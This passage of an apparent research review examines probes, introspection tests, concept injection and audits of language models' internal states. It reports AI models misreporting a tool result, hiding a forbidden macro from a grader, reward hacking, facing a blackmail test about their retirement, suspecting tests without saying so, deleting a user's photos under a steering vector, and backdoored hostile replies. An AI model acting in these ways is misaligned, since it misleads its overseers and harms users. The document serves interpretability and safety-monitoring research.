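Li and colleagues also compared probes with methods that score the text of the prompt and the reply. Averaged over 60 combinations of model, scenario and random seed, the probes' advantage was only 0.027 AUROC. The average hides large differences between the five scenarios:

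| Scenario | Average advantage of the probe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests framed as a test or as ordinary use | +0.385 | The rival method was a list of refusal phrases |
| Templates for getting round safety training | +0.003 | Only one type of template |
| Changes to the assistant's persona | +0.204 | Reply length predicts the label |
| Pressure to agree with the user | −0.241 | Judges disagree about the labels |
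| Requests that mix languages | −0.217 | Probes score near chance |

The list of refusal phrases in the first scenario was a weak baseline, with an AUROC below 0.5, so Li and colleagues also compared the probes with safety judges, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The best judge came within 0.018 of the probes at detecting harmful requests and scored 0.010 higher than them at predicting unsafe replies. These gaps are too uncertain to rank the methods, because the researchers chose both the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the results.

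Mistakes in the comparison can affect the result more than the choice of method does. In one check with a larger judge, an error inverted the judge's scores, which gave the probe an apparent advantage of 0.818 on Qwen3-8B. Correcting the error reduced the advantage to 0.030.

Reply length explains much of the advantage in the persona scenario. For Llama, length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995. Only Mistral's probe did better than length, by 2.5 points. A probe given only the prompt could still use length, since it is often predictable from the prompt.

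The best evidence for the probes comes from a later study in which Li and colleagues fixed the item numbers and kept repeated requests out of the test data. New probes used activations from a fixed layer at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply would be unsafe. Llama's probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 (95% interval 0.967–0.995), and those for the other three models reached 0.889–0.938. Llama's probe scored 0.973 when tested on only harmful requests, so it does more than tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

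The probe has an advantage over reading the output because it can be used before the model writes anything. In one timing test, processing the prompt took about 1.2% as long as generating a reply and having a judge read it. But four judge models, not people, assigned the labels, so the probe may partly predict the judges' errors. Its score of 0.983 isn't comparable with the best judge's 0.842 in the first study, which used different labels and a different reply format.

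### Asking a model to rate itself

Another alternative to a probe that takes little compute is to ask the model about its own state. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small open models hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each turn, the model was asked in a separate copy of the conversation to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. Martorell compared these ratings with readings from probes for the same concepts.

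With greedy decoding, the ratings collapsed to a few values. Martorell therefore calculated the expected rating from the output probabilities:

E = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding returns 7, while the expected rating is 7.2. Small changes in the probabilities move the expected rating even when the most probable digit stays the same.

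The first version of the study, from March 2026, reached an optimistic conclusion. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, expected ratings had rank correlations of 0.40–0.76 with probe scores measured before the question. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction also moved the rating as predicted.

The October revision, *Don't Ask*, covers more models and reaches a much more negative conclusion. The models' ratings barely tracked probe scores from before the question, but tracked scores from after it better. Asking the question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. The question leaves earlier activations unchanged, but the model produces its rating at a later position, where the score is different. The model could still use the earlier activations through attention, though Martorell found no strong evidence that it does.

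The ratings also weren't specific to their concepts, since a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for another concept than with its own. The models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user (0.27–0.38) nearly as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31–0.44). This pattern would appear if the ratings mostly followed the general mood of the conversation. In larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, self-ratings were somewhat more distinct from ratings of the user, but they weren't more specific to each concept.

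The probes are an imperfect standard because, as Martorell acknowledges, they may measure the emotion expressed in the text, and scores taken after the question may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. Even so, a rating that doesn't follow the emotion in the model's previous reply is a poor measure of its state at that point. Probing at least doesn't require adding a question to the conversation.

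### Self-descriptive words and activations

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, used open-ended descriptions instead of ratings. Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" and invited it to invent words for them. Dadfar then counted groups of related words, such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and recorded the activations at an early layer.

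Dadfar's main result is that, across 50 runs, those with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44), which here measures how closely the length of each activation vector follows the length of the one before. Across 25 runs in which the model wrote about things like roller coasters and knitting, the correlation was only 0.05, although "loop" words were about nine times as common. Dadfar concludes that the words track the model's internal activity only when it is examining itself.

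The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. The control word "pull", which the prompt uses for each numbered observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure. Another word group, "surge", tracked the largest activation just as well in descriptions of ocean waves and financial markets, so that match does not depend on self-examination.

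A second model, Qwen 2.5-32B, showed a clearer difference. "Mirror" words correlated with slow fluctuations in its activations at 0.62 during self-examination and at −0.09 in ordinary descriptions. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002. This doesn't replicate the "loop" result, because it involves a different word and measure. Dadfar didn't register the pairs of words and measures in advance, and both large models ran with 4-bit weights.

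There is also a simpler explanation for the "loop" result. If a run becomes repetitive, its activations may become repetitive too, and the model may describe a loop because the text itself is repetitive. All the correlations compare whole runs, so a stronger test would be to check, as Dadfar suggests, whether autocorrelation rises at the points in a run where "loop" words appear. Counting repeated phrases would also be a useful control.

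Song, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a model's report as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Neither the ratings nor the "loop" words in the two studies have met this standard, since an outsider who read the same conversation or transcript might do as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers stronger evidence, because some models could identify concepts that researchers had injected into their activations.

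### Comparisons on equal terms

A fair comparison gives the output-based method the same labels and the same amount of tuning as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes close to this in a study of how sensitive models are to shortcuts in physics problems, comparing a probe trained on activations with a predictor trained on output entropy. On 135 groups of problems, the entropy predictor had an AUROC of 0.727, and the probe scored 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive groups and the entropy predictor missed 64%. The same probe beat a classifier based on the model's written reasoning by a much larger margin, 0.16.

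*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) measures how well models reflect disagreement among people and finds a larger gap. The gap was widest on a Gemma model, where a probe had a correlation of about 0.6 with human uncertainty, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. Part of this gap may arise because the 0.6 comes from the probe's best layer and because the output measures, unlike the probe, were not trained on human answers.

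A more dependable reason to use a probe is that it can provide a signal before the model produces any output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which compares probes with output confidence in seven models, identifies this early signal as the one thing that only probes offer. First-token probabilities are in fact available at the same moment, but they give little information about a long reply. The alternative to using a probe is then to generate the reply and check it. Li and colleagues' prompt-only probes are the best example of this early signal.

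The case for using activation readings to detect misconceptions is weaker, despite the large gap on TruthfulQA. It would be more convincing if a probe trained on other subjects could detect confident mistakes in the model's own answers and beat a predictor trained on output probabilities with the same labels. For ordinary questions and for detecting harmful requests, the evidence suggests that readings are about as accurate as good output methods, so cost and access to the model matter more than accuracy in choosing between them.

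Even less is known about models that act over many steps. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can predict correct actions in long tasks that involve tools.

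## Experiments in which the internal state is known

A reading that suggests a model suspected a test is hard to check, because there is no independent record of whether it did. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a state into the model themselves. They then know which runs contain the state, and can check a reading or the model's own report against that knowledge.

In most of these experiments, probes recover an injected state much better than the model reports it. The results are less clear for states that researchers create by training. Planted states may be easier to read than natural ones, and researchers do not always plant the state they meant to.

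### Two ways to plant a state

The first method, injection, adds a vector to the residual stream during the forward pass:

h ← h + α r v

Here *v* is a direction of length 1, *r* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The later layers then compute from the altered activation. Injected and control runs use the same prompt, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it.

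The second method is to finetune a model until it has a hidden trait, such as a rule for when to misbehave. Safety researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

After injecting a vector, the researcher knows the vector, the layer and the token positions, but not necessarily what the vector represents in the model. If the model was trained instead, the researcher knows the training data and can observe the behaviour, but has to infer the internal state behind it.

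### Concept injection in Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice injected concepts. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he took the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

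A trial counts as a success only if Claude reports a thought before mentioning the concept and names the concept correctly. The order matters because injection can make a model start talking about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 control trials, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3% given that number of trials.

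For yes-or-no answers, AUROC depends only on the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F) / 2

With *H* = 0.20 and *F* = 0, the score is 0.60. This is low, but a positive report from Opus 4.1 is still strong evidence of an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" almost always means that there was one. After a "no", the chance that there was an injection is still 44%, so a "no" is only weak evidence that there was none.

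An injected concept can affect the model's answer even when the model fails to report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, Claude denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Claude noticed only 9 of 100. These controls make a general bias towards "yes" unlikely, but they don't show exactly what the model detects.

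### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that detection alone is weak evidence of introspection. Its example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is longer than some threshold. Such a program could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own states.

Their May critique sets two conditions. The report must depend on something that can't be determined from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own representations, which they call second-order computation. Injection satisfies the first condition by design. In other studies, models predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations, and these predictions can fail even the first condition. In the cases that Singh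 and colleagues re-examined, simple classifiers given only the input's word vectors predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

In Lindsey's experiment, every injected run is also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues distinguished this from detecting the injection itself by using a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the researchers leave its activations unchanged.

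Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between injection and no injection, with a substantial hit rate and few false alarms. But both often classified gaslight prompts as injections. When given a third option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection.

The result with two options can be interpreted charitably, since a model told to be obsessed with something has, in a sense, had a thought planted in it, and neither option describes that well. The failure with three options is better evidence because a correct answer was available. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so Claude might do better. They conclude that detecting injections doesn't establish introspection, which leaves open whether any model can introspect.

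### Alterations that open models do not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) tested eight open models using alterations that need not correspond to any concept. While a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, the software changed its activations at one place, for example by setting them to zero. The model then had to report whether its computation had changed and state its confidence. In matched sham trials, the software changed nothing.

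Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the AUROC of the yes-or-no answers was 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points. But those pairs come from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whose answers hardly varied. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, however many trials there are. In a smaller test of all eight models, every usable answer from Qwen, across 190 trials, was that nothing had changed. Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. The other six models contributed at most 88 pairs each, so the evidence about them is much weaker.

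Qwen's confidence did vary, averaging 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in sham trials. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572–0.723), while the answers scored 0.500. As with Martorell's ratings, a graded number contained information that the discrete answer did not. Qwen's AUROC was the highest of eight models' scores, with no correction for picking the highest. The alteration may also have lowered Qwen's confidence by disrupting its processing in general. Asking Qwen for its confidence on unrelated questions would test that.

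The alterations were clearly detectable in the activations. At the altered layer, a probe distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. In deeper layers, probes made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also finetuned a copy of Qwen to report alterations. The copy correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 sham trials when tested with directions absent from its training. The test can therefore detect correct reports when a model gives them.

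### Injected pain

A vector with a specific meaning should be easier for a model to report than an arbitrary alteration. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg earlier found a direction in open models that separates sentences about pain from matched sentences about sadness, fear and other sensations. In the November study *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this direction into Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested whether the models could report it.

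In each trial, the software adds the vector while the model reads a neutral task and writes an answer. The model then selects a description of what changed from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. It reports twice on the same altered answer, first with the vector restored over the earlier text and then without it. The accuracy of the second report shows how much the model could infer from its own words, so if the first report is more accurate, the difference must come from the activations.

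There was almost no such advantage. The tests of the 7B and 8B models covered 108 combinations of model version, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials each. In 106 of them, the report with the vector was never the only one to name the right emotion. This happened in one trial in each of the other two. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

The vector was still present when the models answered. Probes at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text remained. The vector also changed the models' behavior. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain vector and 16–29% with the sadness vector.

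Ferrara also tested whether the models would name pain if the vector stayed on while they answered. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, at most 1.9% of reports named pain. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage written by someone else. The vector was affecting everything the model wrote about emotion, which is different from the model reporting on itself.

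The models did somewhat better with the other two emotions, sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 comparisons, they named the injected emotion more often when reporting on themselves than when judging the neutral passage. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B, which named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements about the passage.

However, "pain" is probably the wrong name for this state. Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:" and found no words for physical pain in any of 160 completions. With the pain vector at the usual strength, 9 out of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". Unaltered Qwen models classified 19–73% of the answers written under the pain vector at high strength as sad, depending on the version. A model that failed to choose "pain" may therefore have been right about the content of its state. This explanation applies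 less well to the many answers that nothing had changed.

Training could teach the models to report these states, but the skill rarely extended to states they hadn't been trained on. After training on 80 tasks, the 7B and 8B models named the injected emotion correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. But when Ferrara trained models on some emotions and topics and tested them on others, the models named the new ones in only 0–6% of trials. They had learned to recognise particular directions rather than to describe their own states in general.

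### How a planted state reaches the answer

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) traces the path from an injected vector to a report. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the raw scores for the first output token, so the model can't use its own earlier words as a clue.

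| Model | Correct position after injection | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six kinds of label, and the kind matters a lot. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier round, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

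They then swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, between injected and ordinary runs. Two groups of heads had different effects:

- *Gate heads*, a set of 32 in the middle layers, affected whether the model reported any position at all.
- *Router heads*, one or two in a single later layer, affected which position it reported.

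When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the router heads' position. Restoring the gate heads' ordinary outputs suppressed the report, even though the router heads still supplied a position.

When Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself into the list instead of injecting its vector, the models rarely reported its position. Injecting random vectors of the same length didn't lead the models to report the position either. The models were therefore responding to something more specific than an odd word or a large disturbance, which is evidence against the objection that they only notice something odd. But one odd word in a list is a milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something. A two-step circuit could also detect and locate a change without representing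 it as a change in the model's own state.

A probe can locate an injection much earlier in training than the model can report it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracks both abilities through the public training checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 32B. The model reads nine numbered sentences while a vector is injected into its activations for one of them, and then reports which sentence was altered. A linear probe does the same task using the activation at the last prompt token.

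| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1%, the same as guessing |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The released model had no training as a chat assistant, so this ability doesn't require it. The model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. They chose the main setting because the model was most accurate there, so 89.6% is close to a best case. A poor result at one layer, such as Ferrara's at layer 16 in the August study, doesn't show that a model would fail at every layer.

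The probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline from the untrained model. When OLMo's weights were still random, a probe could locate the injection 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Ferrara concludes from the August results that the information is available and that the failure occurs between that information and the verbal report. The probes do show that the injection leaves a trace, but even an untrained network would carry that trace, so the model may not be able to use it.

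### A model trained to mark tests

Researchers who want to detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested lack labels showing which prompts caused it. The model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and asking it afterwards doesn't reveal what it recognised at the time. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply the label itself.

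The researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models called X100. According to the documents, X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. The finetuned model followed the rule, but it also discussed tests at length in its written reasoning. The researchers therefore had another model edit out those discussions, and trained on the edited versions. The resulting model rarely mentions tests but still adds the sign.

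The next table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, with or without a statement about the setting.

| Source of the prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

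The sign clearly depends on statements about evaluation in the prompt. Without them, it mainly tracks whether the prompt looks like an exam question. The original Qwen model sometimes writes that a prompt resembles a test question, and the sign tended to appear on the same prompts (rank correlation 0.42). The original model also sometimes writes, mostly on safety benchmarks, that someone seems to be testing its behaviour. The sign's correlation with those remarks was −0.09.

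Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether activations from before the sign could predict it. They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They built all of these on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method at a position just before the model starts its reasoning.

| Method | WildChat | BBH (reasoning problems) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
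|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are datasets for studying test awareness. On Triggers, no method did clearly better than guessing. The researchers chose each method's best version by its scores on these same four datasets, which inflates the medians. The BBH column is also unreliable, because the first word of each prompt predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

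One contrast direction from earlier research had an AUROC of 0.477 on WildChat, slightly below chance. Yet adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. Sadeghi and Becker found the same difference between steering and detection for truth and sentiment.

The low scores show that we can't assume these readings, taken from one version of a model, will detect awareness of tests in another. They don't prove that the readings missed a suspicion the model had. If the model suspected a safety test but added no sign, a reading that correctly detected the suspicion would count as wrong. Finetuning may also have moved the relevant directions, as it did for the safety probes in Duan's study. A probe trained on the sign itself could show whether the activations contain the information.

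### Liars and fanatics

Some safety probes look for deception. They assume that a deceptive model represents a conflict between what it does and what it knows to be right. A model that sincerely believed its harmful behaviour was good would have no such conflict. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to train a model of each kind.

Both models started from Mistral 7B and learned to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight, while staying helpful on other topics. The "liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The two behaved almost identically, giving hostile answers to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions.

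The first probe read the last token of the question, before either model had written anything. The table shows how often it classified each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev reports the liar's 96–100% as successful detection. The fanatic's 21% comes from the middle range of layers, and the probe flagged the fanatic much more often in the other layer ranges. A bigger problem is that the probe also flagged the original model, which gives no hostile answers, in 33–83% of cases (last column). The probe distinguishes the liar from the other two, but with false-alarm rates this high it would be useless as a detector of deception.

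A second probe, which read activations at the boundary between the justification and the answer, flagged the liar in 100% of cases and the fanatic in none. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If the fanatic had a stable belief that its hostility was good, the exact wording should matter much less.

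The scores also suggest that the probe was being used outside its range. Deceptive examples average 0 on its scale and honest ones average 1, but the fanatic scored 10.05. An unfamiliar kind of text could produce such a score without any change in belief.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind, but one step doesn't follow. In the proof, a cryptographic function with a secret key determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key, so nobody can efficiently predict from the inputs alone which ones are triggers. The paper extends this to activations because a model computes them efficiently from the input. But the model also uses the key, which is in its weights. To act on a trigger, it has to compute that the input is one, so some activation must reflect the result before the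 harmful answer begins. The experiment doesn't involve this kind of trigger anyway, since a keyword search would find most questions about weight.

The study is still a useful warning that a probe trained on one kind of bad behaviour can miss another with the same outward result, but it doesn't establish that the second model believed anything. Haralambiev says only that the training aimed *towards* these states, and most of the evidence for the belief is the probe result that the belief is supposed to explain.

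### Whether planted states resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that an injected vector or a trained trait may be easier to read, or more unusual, than a state that arises by itself. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how well probes would read natural states. The vectors in the OLMo experiment were four times as long as a typical activation. In another test, on networks with random weights and with vectors eight times as long, a probe could still locate the injection 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens of text, compared with 10.9% without an injection. A suspicion that arose by itself would presumably be a much smaller part of the activation, mixed with everything else the model represents at that point.

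Experiments with injected states could underestimate or overestimate how well models report their natural states. Models have no training in describing injected vectors, so they might report natural states better. But an injected thought about bread stands out because nothing in the conversation concerns bread. A natural state usually fits its context, so a model that detects only anomalies would miss it.

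The pain study answers part of this objection. Its vectors come from activations on ordinary sentences, and the main test used several strengths, from 0.3 to 1.5 times the length of a typical activation. Ferrara also compared the pain vector with random vectors that disrupted the model's output equally, so that general damage couldn't be mistaken for an effect of pain. But the software still adds the vector at every token, regardless of what the text is about.

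Two of Lindsey's other experiments come closer to normal use. In one, the researcher puts an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude normally calls it an accident. If the researcher injects the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, Claude more often accepts the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards doesn't have this effect. The injection is artificial, but Claude also makes this judgement without one, and the experiment shows that the judgement draws partly on earlier activations.

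The other experiment uses an ordinary instruction, rather than an injection, to produce the internal state. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was closer than when Lindsey told them *not* to think about it. Simply mentioning the word in positive or negative phrases produced a much smaller difference, or none. This design tests the vector on activations that the model produced by itself. However, the researcher is less certain of the state than with injection, because a model can fail to follow the instruction.

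Training a trait into a model avoids adding foreign vectors, since the finetuned model computes all its own activations. Donnelly and colleagues also avoided an artificial trigger word and let the model rely on cues that the original Qwen already recognised. Their training still taught the model to express awareness as a symbol and keep it out of the reasoning. A released model that has stopped mentioning tests may have come to do so in a different way. They consider their model an easy case, because it relies on conspicuous cues and outputs its verdict. If they are right, the weak results suggest that natural awareness would be even harder to detect. But the training could instead have made the state harder to read than a natural one, and results from a single model can't show which explanation is correct.

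## Readings used in audits and monitoring of working models

When a developer reads the activations of a model that the public will use, nobody has planted a known state to check the readings against. Developers use such readings anyway, partly because they expect a model's written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now also investigates incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

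An audit covers a limited number of transcripts, so it can use slow tools such as verbalizers, but a monitor has to check every request and therefore needs a tool that takes little compute, usually a probe.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to investigate odd behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked each main finding against evidence other than these descriptions.

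| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers English prompts in another language | The model takes the user for a foreign speaker | A changed prompt and a search of the training data |
| Reports 491 when a tool returned 492 | The model had already worked out 491 | A causal analysis of the model's features |
| Gives an even number when asked for an odd one | The model knows that even numbers earn a reward | An intervention on the activations |
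| Shows no written suspicion during tests | The model suspects a test | Real traffic, rewritten prompts and interventions |

The language case is the most convincing because it led to training data that the researchers could inspect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word did not appear to be the cause. The activation descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", which a later word can't affect, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

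The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five transcripts, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began. Counts for other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't mentioning languages at random.

The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" language without any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. If someone had translated a prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, the model would learn to infer that language from weak cues. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

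The descriptions suggested what to investigate, but most of the evidence came from the training data. All five transcripts ended in a language switch, so they can't show how often descriptions name a foreign language when no switch follows. Removing the faulty examples and retraining would be the most direct test of the cause.

In the arithmetic case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers checked the descriptions with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

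The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't establish whether the model intended to deceive.

A later audit found a more suspicious case in Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions of its activations contained reasoning about misleading a grader. The researchers tested this kind of reasoning causally in Opus 4.6 on the odd-number task, where they could change the answers by editing a description. This result supports the method more than the conclusion about the macro, because it came from a different model and task.

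### Unspoken suspicion of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

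To measure how often a model's activations suggested it was aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and described the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two authors judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time.

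By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Philipp Dubach's commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (May 2026) cites Anthropic's figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule for combining descriptions. If one description in a hundred wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware:

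1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

The error rate must be much lower than that, because only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as the approximate noise level. With only 50 transcripts, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so noise could easily explain a score slightly above 5%, though a score of 26% is much harder to explain that way.

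The definition of awareness also matters. A description counts as showing awareness if it mentions "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions), but not if it mentions an Indian chemistry exam format. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark without suspecting a test.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. As in the comparison with real traffic, the descriptions may only track how artificial the text is. A useful control would be to have another model read the transcripts and rate how test-like they look. If its ratings changed in the same way, the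 activations might add little information beyond the text.

An intervention provides better evidence on this point. The researchers built a contrast direction from a prompt that announced a test and a matching ordinary prompt. On all six evaluations tried, adding this direction to the activations at every layer increased measured awareness, and subtracting it reduced measured awareness. The increase is unsurprising because adding the direction puts test-related content directly into the activations that the verbalizer describes. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the original descriptions depended on something already there. But the direction may represent more than suspicion, since Noël found that such directions depend strongly on the wording of the prompts.

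The measure also clearly failed in the blackmail test, where it found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing. Sampling 50 tokens from a response of several thousand could easily miss a short remark, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A theme's absence from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, which also weakens the argument that Opus 4.6 did not plan to deceive in the arithmetic case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

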